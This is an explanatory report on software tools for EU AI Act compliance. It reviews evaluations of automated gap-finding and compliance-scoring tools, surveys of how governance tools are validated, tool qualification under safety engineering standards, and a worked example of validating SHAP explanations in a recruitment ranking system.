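A list of duties does not tell a company which ones it has failed to meet. Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, present a system for this next step, called GapToCompliance, which they developed at the travel technology company Amadeus. It takes a completed compliance questionnaire and identifies specific technical gaps. Its taxonomy has 20 types of gap in four areas: accuracy, robustness, logging and human oversight. The types for logging and oversight are:

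| Logging gaps | Human oversight gaps |
| --- | --- |
| The log misses required kinds of event | Planned oversight measures are absent or incomplete |
| Entries lack fields or are not linked to inputs and outputs | The interface does not let people understand the system and intervene |
| The organisation deletes logs too early | People cannot disregard, override and reverse outputs in time |
| Staff log by hand, or the system logs only a sample | No automatic notification reaches the overseer |
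| Entries are not linked to the system's version | Overseers lack information about limits and how to interpret outputs |

Distinguishing between the types matters because each requires a different fix. A provider that deletes logs too early can change a setting, while one whose system does not record overrides may have to rebuild part of its software.

GapToCompliance first applies keyword rules. Some phrases indicate that a control exists and cancel a suspected gap, but words such as "partially" or "roadmap" in the supporting note can restore it. For example, if the ranking system's provider answers "yes" when asked whether recruiters can reverse a decision, but adds "partially, for unsent rejections", the rules can still flag a gap. If no rule applies and the answer is ambiguous, a language model chooses from the same list of types. Finally, a language model compares all the answers and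 removes any gap that another answer clearly contradicts.

Driouich and colleagues tested GapToCompliance on 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems, in which two experts had identified 37 gaps. It achieved an F1 score, which combines the share of gaps found with the share of reported gaps that are real, of 0.831. The best alternative, GPT-4o with a few examples in its prompt, scored 0.533. The published percentages correspond to 32 of the 37 gaps found and 8 false reports for GapToCompliance, and 24 gaps found and 29 false reports for GPT-4o. This large reduction in false reports would save a compliance officer a lot of work.

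However, the test included only 37 gaps, so the 95% interval for the share found runs from about 72% to 94%. The breakdown of the test set shows only two of the five logging gaps (early deletion and badly structured entries) and no case in which people could not override an output. The overall score is therefore weak evidence that GapToCompliance can find missing log events or missing override controls. Driouich and colleagues also did not formally measure how well the two experts agreed across the test set.

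One of the logging rules is stricter than the law. It requires fields such as an operator's ID and risk flags, which Article 12 does not require for a system like the ranking software.

More fundamentally, GapToCompliance assesses an organisation's description of its system rather than the system itself. Its rule on early deletion had a perfect score because comparing a stated retention period with six months is easy. If the provider writes "six months" but its software deletes entries sooner, the rule will not flag a gap. Driouich and colleagues warn of false assurance and call for qualified people to review the results.

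### How closely tools agree with legal experts

#### Checking documentation

Other tools examine the technical documentation that Article 11 requires providers to prepare. In *Simplifying software compliance*, a study led from ETH Zurich, Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025) turned the documentation requirements into 65 yes-or-no questions. They then wrote draft documentation for two demonstration systems, one for credit approval and one for predicting medical costs, based on tutorials published by IBM.

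They tested ChatGPT and a tool called DoXpert. DoXpert splits a document into paragraphs, finds those closest in meaning to each question and has GPT-4 answer using only those paragraphs. If the paragraphs don't contain the answer, GPT-4 should reply that it cannot answer.

By the researchers' own answer key, 67 of the 130 answers were missing from the first drafts. The published percentages imply that DoXpert found 48 of these gaps and wrongly flagged four answers as missing. The researchers used its reports to fill in missing information, which roughly doubled the length of both documents. Three legal experts then judged the revised versions.

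DoXpert agreed with the majority of the experts on 84.6% of questions for the medical system and 96.9% for the credit system. This sounds impressive, but the experts now considered most answers satisfactory, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 81.5% and 93.9%. DoXpert beat it by two questions per document. The counts for both documents together, again calculated from the published percentages, are more informative:

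| Method | Remaining gaps found, of 16 | Satisfactory answers wrongly flagged, of 114 | Agreement with the majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "yes" | 0 | 0 | 88% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 1 | 2 | 87% |
| DoXpert | 5 | 1 | 91% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 10 | 58 | 51% |

DoXpert missed 11 of the 16 gaps that the experts found. The test was harder than it might have been because the researchers had already repaired most of the gaps the tool could detect. But a provider would also revise its documents until DoXpert reported no more gaps, so a clean report would be poor evidence that nothing is missing.

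The revisions also show how easily added text can change a result. After the researchers added a link to the installation instructions for the medical system, DoXpert changed its answer to "yes", but two of the three experts still considered the information missing or insufficient. For the credit system, the researchers added paragraphs describing several layers of human oversight. DoXpert accepted these too, although it could not check whether the oversight took place.

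At least one expert disagreed with the others on 21.5% of questions for the credit system and 32.3% for the medical system, mostly about how much detail was enough. The study used language models from 2023 and a draft of the Act, so its percentages do not describe what current tools can do.

#### Scoring compliance

In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) built a larger test with newer models. They had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented systems in eight areas, including hiring. Each excerpt concerned Article 9, 10, 12, 14 or 15, and they told the model to build violations into two thirds of them. Six people with legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers, scored the excerpts, with three people rating each one from 1 (very probably not compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant).

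Ten language models then scored the same excerpts. Marino and colleagues measured each model's agreement with the median human score on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, with large differences counting more heavily. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 0.863 and was within one point of the median for all but seven excerpts. OpenAI's o3-mini came last with 0.624. It scored 54% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and 2% lower, so it would often have given providers too favourable an assessment. GPT-4o was also lenient, and instructing it to be harsh reduced this but made its scores less accurate in other respects.

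The best models were thus close to a typical legal reader on this task, and the models available in late 2026 may be closer still. The remaining uncertainty is largely about what the correct scores are. Agreement among the experts was only 0.651 on a related scale, partly because one tended to score low and another high. They gave one excerpt about risk management in credit scoring a 1 and two 5s. Courts have not yet interpreted these articles and most of the standards are unfinished, so a model can match the experts' median score and still be wrong about the law.

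The excerpts are also easier to assess than a real case. A compliance review often involves a long exchange between lawyers, engineers and authorities, while the models received one fixed text. Marino and colleagues made sure that text described the system's faults, but a real provider may not know about a fault or may leave it out.

#### Checking several laws at once

PASTA, the tool built by Yang and colleagues, compares each section of a 23-section description of an AI system with the articles of five legal texts, including the EU AI Act and the GDPR, skipping irrelevant pairs. Checking a system against all five takes under two minutes and costs about $3. Three lawyers rated 324 pairs of sections and articles from the AI Act and a Californian privacy law. The correlation between PASTA's ratings and theirs was 0.626 for the severity of violations and 0.761 for relevance, where 1 would mean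 an identical order.

PASTA's severity ratings were within one point of the lawyers' median in 94% of cases, but most of these were pairs with little or no violation, and PASTA tended to underrate serious violations. Underrating is more dangerous than overrating in a compliance tool, because a company that sees a low severity rating may not ask a lawyer to look. Yang and colleagues describe the tendency as caution.

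In a separate study, 12 AI practitioners used PASTA on their own systems. They took 28 minutes on average to write the description, and half of them discovered legal duties they had not considered. One said they might simply delete a passage if PASTA flagged it. Marino and colleagues are also concerned that providers could adjust their documentation to get a better assessment from a model. For example, the provider of the ranking system could remove a statement that the training data contain few older applicants. The score might improve, but the employer would lose the warning.

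### Whether orientation is enough

Providers of checkers can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that they promise only orientation. Tao and colleagues report that checkers often describe their results as informational and that many recommend a professional review. Six of the eight questionnaire tools displayed a disclaimer. A tool that offers to classify a system's risk does its job if the classification is correct, even if it never examines a log. ZwillGen likewise recommends using the Commission's checker as "a starting review, not a decision engine".

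Orientation is also valuable for small companies. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that a compliance assessment can take two and a half days and cost €7,500 per system. A start-up that has never heard of Annex III can use a free checker to learn in ten minutes that its recruitment software is high-risk, which it might otherwise have learned from an authority or a customer.

But people may still rely on the result despite the disclaimer. A manager may forward the report without the web page that carried the warning, or attach it to a governance platform as evidence for a completed task, and a customer may accept it as an assurance. Tao and colleagues call the danger a "false sense of compliance". Their study did not measure how often people use checker reports this way, so the risk is plausible but has not been observed. Claims like Enzai's make it more likely because they encourage customers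 to treat a completed assessment as proof.

The defence that checkers only offer orientation is also weaker when a checker wrongly labels a system "not high-risk", because orientation is enough only if it leads to a closer look. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 companies use a checker, 200 of them have high-risk systems, and the checker is wrong for 5% of each group. It will classify 40 ordinary systems as high-risk, which a lawyer can correct at some cost. It will also classify 10 high-risk systems as not high-risk, and their providers will then have no reason to consult a lawyer or read Articles 9 to 15.

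Someone who knows both the system and the law should therefore review a favourable result before a company relies on it. The company should also save its answers, the date and the version of the checker, so that a reviewer can see which facts the result depended on. Before pasting internal documents into a chat assistant, it needs to know where the vendor stores them and who can read them. Checker vendors could help by putting the disclaimer in the exported report, next to a list of the articles the tool did not assess.

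## How the tools themselves are validated

Before relying on a tool, a provider needs evidence that the tool does what the provider uses it for, in the provider's own setting. Gathering this evidence, called tool validation, involves four separate questions. The table applies them to an alert that warns the employer in the running example about unusual applications.

| Question | What a good result looks like |
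| --- | --- |
| Does the tool compute what its maker claims? | Testers feed in a batch of unusual applications, and the alert goes off |
| Can its users work it? | Recruiters understand the alert and know what to do next |
| Does it improve the outcome? | The employer wrongly rejects fewer applicants than it would without the alert |
| Does its output count as evidence for the legal duty? | The stored alerts show that the employer monitored the system, as Article 26 requires |

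A tool can pass some of these tests and fail others. The alert may go off at the right moment and every recruiter may understand it, but it will change nothing if nobody has the authority to pause the ranking. Similarly, a log can be good legal evidence without improving decisions.

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, distinguish usability, efficacy and effectiveness. Usability is how easily particular people can use a tool. Efficacy is whether the tool can produce the intended result under ideal conditions, and effectiveness is whether it does so in practice. If recruiters complete a tutorial on a new explanation screen, that is evidence of its usability, but showing its effectiveness would require comparing decisions made with and without it.

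### What surveys of tools have found

In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 226 tools and found that only 82 (36.3%) came with any evidence that their makers had checked usability or effectiveness. The paper gives the number without such evidence as 151 (63.7%), but 226 minus 82 is 144, which matches the percentage.

The review counted only checks mentioned in a tool's own documentation and ignored later studies by outsiders. Even an invented case study counted as a check. The review also left out very narrow tools, such as those for a single explanation method, so its percentage is weak evidence about libraries like LIME.

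About 64 of the 82 tools were for developers. Nine were for end-users, a group that would include recruiters who read a score, and eight were for the people a system affects. Tested tools are therefore scarcest for human oversight and for explanations to applicants.

Berman and colleagues analysed 37 publications on 27 tools to see how tool makers and researchers had evaluated them. They had chosen the tools for variety from a list compiled in late 2022. Most of the evaluations concerned usability, and only four publications directly discussed effectiveness. Typical methods were workshops, worked examples and interviews with a few participants, whom the researchers often recruited through their own networks or among computer science students.

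Many of these evaluations were presented as realistic, but they relied on a few public data sets, including US census records from 1994. They also tended to involve one person working alone with a tool. In a company, a developer who finds a bias has to persuade a manager to delay the release, and a test with one user at a time cannot show whether that happens. Berman and colleagues point out that a tool that fits easily into existing work may fail for that reason if its purpose is to change how people work.

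Practitioners also doubted whether some tools used sound methods. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues catalogued 390 tools for auditing AI and interviewed 35 auditors for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024). One auditor at a start-up was "still not convinced of the validity, even, of some of those methods". Another pointed out that software that randomly alters inputs may test combinations no real user would have. Buyers cannot always check for such faults themselves, because 42% of the explanation tools were proprietary, compared with 22% of all tools.

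*Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023) reviewed AI governance tools published mainly by governments and international organisations. It found that more than 38% of them mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three measures that researchers had criticised as unsuitable for the purpose. IAPP's *The well intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* discusses the four-fifths rule, SHAP and LIME in this context, and reports that six of 18 tools used by national governments referred to SHAP or LIME. Because any mention counted, the 38% could include guides that warned readers about a measure. The finding also concerns how people use these measures, since SHAP can be suitable for explaining one score but unsuitable for proving that a whole system is fair.

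These surveys are partly out of date, because three of the four collected their tools before the end of 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft. In 2026, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos described validation in real development work as rare, but they cited Kuehnert and colleagues and a 2023 review rather than a new count. Some recent compliance tools, such as GapToCompliance and PASTA, have been tested, but their makers did not measure whether the AI systems became more compliant afterwards.

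### How safety engineering qualifies tools

Engineers who build cars, aircraft and industrial control systems have long had to justify their trust in the software tools they use, a process called "tool qualification". A faulty compiler can introduce errors when it translates correct source code into a program that a computer can run, and a faulty test tool can miss errors that are already there.

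IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, divides development tools into three classes:

- **T1** tools cannot affect the finished program. A text editor is an example.
- **T2** tools check the program. They can miss a fault but cannot create one.
- **T3** tools produce something that ends up in the program, as a compiler does.

Engineers must assess how far they rely on T2 and T3 tools and how those tools could fail. For T3 tools they also need evidence that the tool meets its specification.

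ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, adds the chance that somebody will notice an error. It combines the two considerations into a tool confidence level:

| Effect of a tool error | Very likely to be noticed | May be noticed | Likely to be missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cannot introduce or hide a safety fault | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| Can introduce or hide a safety fault | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |

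A tool at level 1 needs no qualification. At levels 2 and 3, engineers can qualify a tool by drawing on experience from earlier use, assessing how the vendor developed it, testing it, or choosing one developed to a safety standard. For the most hazardous vehicle functions, the standard recommends the last two methods over the others.

In aviation, DO-330 has five qualification levels for tools, from TQL-5 (the lightest) to TQL-1. The level depends on what a tool error could do and how badly a failure of the software could affect the aircraft. A tool that writes code for the most critical software needs TQL-1. A tool that tests the same software normally needs only TQL-5, but it needs TQL-4 if engineers use its result to justify skipping other checks. If people verify everything the tool produces, it needs no qualification.

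ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to validate the software they use in their quality systems before first use and, where appropriate, after changes. The validation effort must be proportionate to the risk of the particular use, and the standard does not define tool classes.

All four standards require more evidence when an unnoticed tool error could do more harm. Suppose a program that extracts facts from CVs makes a mistake in 1% of 10,000 applications (an illustrative figure). If recruiters check every extracted fact and catch 90% of the mistakes, 10 applicants are affected, compared with 100 if nobody checks. The same program therefore needs much stronger evidence when its output goes unchecked. Compliance checkers raise the same issue as the DO-330 test tool. A checker needs little validation if it only prompts a company to call a lawyer,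 but a lot if its "not high-risk" result replaces the lawyer.

This approach only partly transfers to AI tools. A compiler's specification is the definition of its programming language, but nobody has agreed on a specification for the correct explanation of a score. Engineers can verify that a library calculates Shapley values properly and still disagree about whether Shapley values are what an applicant needs. Qualification also applies only to a specific version and setting, and many AI libraries release several versions a year. Vendors of compilers and test tools deal with this by selling qualification kits, which contain test cases that customers run on their own computers. Makers of explanation and logging tools could do the same.

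### Whether EN 18286 requires tool validation

EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management system. The public part of its October 2025 draft, prEN 18286, contains no requirement to validate software tools. Such a requirement would fit best in clause 7.1 on resources or clause 8.4 on verification and validation, which are only in the paid part. A provider should check both clauses in the final standard before deciding how to treat its tools.

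The draft defines verification as confirming, with objective evidence, that something fulfils specified requirements. For validation, those requirements must also be adequate for the intended purpose. Its example is a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water that a laboratory can also validate for human blood serum. Even if the procedure works in water, the laboratory still has to show that it works in serum. Similarly, testing an explanation library on credit data does not validate it for job applications.

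The draft also lets providers show compliance by means other than harmonised standards, including technical solutions they develop themselves. It gives the example of a maker of AI fall detectors that bases its solution on an in-depth risk assessment of that use. The company in the running example could therefore build its explanations on an open-source library, but would have to show that this approach meets the relevant requirement.

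A medical device manufacturer that follows ISO 13485 already has to validate any governance platform it uses as part of its quality system. The recruitment software company may have no explicit duty to validate its tools, although it makes the same sort of claims based on them.

### From legal duties to checks

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* is a starting point for deciding what to check. It breaks the Act down into 11 requirements, 48 sub-requirements and 66 verification activities. Each activity is either a control, such as confirming that a procedure exists, or a test of how something behaves. The activities each target the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product.

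Only 13 of the 66 activities are tests. All seven activities for human oversight are controls, as are all four for record keeping. An assessor who followed the list would confirm that an operator can override the system and that logs exist, but would not measure whether operators catch errors or whether the logs are complete. The activity for explanations counts as a test, but it checks only whether the system provides understandable explanations using a recognised technique. A system that used SHAP and presented its output clearly could pass even if the attributions were misleading.

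The same gap appears in the mapping's case study, an AI system that detects cyberattacks on vehicles at the manufacturer Scania. Engineers there use SHAP to validate which features contribute to an alarm, but the case study reports no test of SHAP itself. The mapping excludes IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 because they apply to specific sectors or uses, so it also omits their rules on qualifying tools. The mapping is presented as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, so a provider can add the missing tests.

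Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied how one start-up turned the Act's legal text into tasks. Jarvers was the start-up's AI governance officer, and the company's products are not high-risk. The researchers condensed the Act into 14 requirements, and in November 2025 eight staff members spent 90 minutes proposing and ranking ways to meet them. This produced a 12-month plan, with tasks entered in the same project tracker as the company's other work.

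Eight of the 14 first steps were to draw diagrams or to write or update documents. For human oversight, the first step was to document the existing design with screenshots and workflow diagrams. Only one was to install a tool. The team chose Langfuse for logging because it also helped them investigate errors that customers reported. This probably made them more likely to use it, but a tool chosen for debugging may not record everything Article 12 requires. The study tracked the work for eight weeks and did not test whether the logs met the legal duty.

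One participant complained that the requirements "could mean everything and nothing". A team cannot tell whether a tool meets requirements this vague until someone describes what the tool should achieve.

### A procedure for judging a tool

These sources and the safety standards suggest the following procedure:

1. **Describe the use.** Write down which duty the tool serves, who acts on its output and which other check it replaces. If the tool has several uses, assess each one separately.
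2. **Estimate the harm.** Ask what an unnoticed error could do and who would be in a position to notice it. The answer determines how many of the next steps are necessary.
3. **Test the computation.** Run the tool on cases with known answers, using the provider's own data and settings.
4. **Test the users.** Ask the people who will work with the tool to interpret its output, and compare their answers with the truth.
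5. **Compare outcomes.** Measure decisions made with and without the tool.
6. **Compare the output with the legal text.** List each element of the article and mark which ones the output covers. For the rest, name another source of evidence.
7. **Record and repeat.** Store the results with the tool's version and settings, name a person responsible, and repeat the affected tests after each change.

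For a low-risk use, the provider can skip the tests of users and outcomes. It should set the pass marks before testing, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

#### SHAP in the ranking system

Suppose the ranking model consists of decision trees and the software company wants to explain its scores with SHAP. The company has three uses in mind:

| Use | Harm from an unnoticed error | Would somebody notice? | Tests needed |
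| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers check whether the model uses age | The company sells a model that uses age | Probably, since they can change the age and rerun the model | Computation |
| Recruiters see attributions during review | They accept a wrong score | Perhaps, since the application is on the same screen | Computation, users and outcomes |
| The employer quotes attributions to rejected applicants | An applicant checks the wrong record or drops a valid complaint | Hardly ever, since applicants cannot run the model | All of these, plus a check of each explanation |

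To test the computation, the company can build a small model with 10 features and calculate the exact Shapley values from all 1,024 sets of features. SHAP's results should match apart from rounding. The company can also check whether the attributions for each of the 10,000 monthly applications add up to the difference between its score and the average score.

SHAP's attributions can add up correctly even when the comparison group is unsuitable. Suppose an applicant scores 71, all applicants average 52 and shortlisted applicants average 84 (illustrative figures). The attributions should add up to +19 if the comparison group is all applicants, or −13 if it is the shortlist. SHAP passes the check either way, so the company also has to confirm that the comparison group suits the use it described in step 1.

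For the user test, 20 recruiters could each answer 10 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant's score would have changed without a certificate. The testers find the correct answers by rerunning the model. Some questions should involve features whose effects cancel out, because the attribution is then zero even though the feature matters. If 150 of the 200 answers are correct, accuracy is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69% to 81%, compared with 50% for guessing. The interval should probably be wider, because answers from the same recruiter tend to be alike.

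Comparing outcomes takes far more work. Suppose recruiters catch 70% of planted errors without attributions, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 80%. It needs about 290 planted errors in each group, or 580 in total. If one in five outputs is wrong, as in the employer's review queue, the trial requires 2,900 reviews, which take about 193 hours at four minutes each. This helps explain why so few tool makers measure effectiveness. A smaller trial would still be worthwhile because it could reveal a large drop in performance.

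The attributions can help meet Article 13, but they give only part of an answer under Article 86 because they leave out the cut-off and whether a recruiter read the application.

The company could therefore let its developers use SHAP once the computation tests succeed. It should add attributions to the recruiters' screen only after testing them with recruiters. For rejected applicants, it would do better to have the employer quote statements checked by rerunning the model. It should repeat the computation tests after every SHAP update.

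### Certificates and catalogue listings

Vendors often present certificates, catalogue entries or download figures instead of test results. These can be informative, but each is evidence for a narrower claim than a buyer might think.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The vendor has processes for governing AI | Whether the product works, and whether a customer's system meets the Act |
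| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | The vendor has processes for managing information security | Whether the tool's output is correct |
| Tool qualification under a safety standard | A particular version is suitable for the stated uses | Other versions and other uses |
| Peer-reviewed paper | The method achieved the reported results in the researchers' tests | Whether the vendor implemented it correctly, and how it performs on the provider's data |
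| Catalogue listing | The tool exists and somebody has described it | Whether the description is accurate |
| Many downloads | Many people have obtained the tool | Whether it suits any particular purpose |

The start-up that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied held both ISO certificates before the workshop. Its developers still had to work out what their products should log and how to document them, because the certificates concern the organisation, while the Act's requirements apply to each AI system.

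Catalogues can spread poor methods. Kaye and Dixon found at least 12 entries in the OECD's catalogue that mentioned, recommended or used the measures they criticised. They argue that organisations hosting such catalogues act as gatekeepers and should take responsibility for quality. The OECD says it does not vet or endorse entries, so a listing should not count as evidence of a tool's quality. Popularity is also a poor guide. In the survey by Ojewale and colleagues, SHAP was the most popular tool on GitHub for analysing model performance, but the survey also cites research arguing that people easily misuse Shapley values.

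Ojewale and colleagues suggest that policymakers could require audit tools to undergo academic peer review or vetting by regulators. This would help buyers who lack the expertise to test a method themselves. But reviewers would assess the method in general, so the provider would still have to test the version it uses, with its own settings and users. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that makers publish their validation process and results as part of the tool, which would be quicker to introduce than required review. A provider that buys a commercial tool can already ask for this in the contract, including new test results with each release and test cases to run on its own data.
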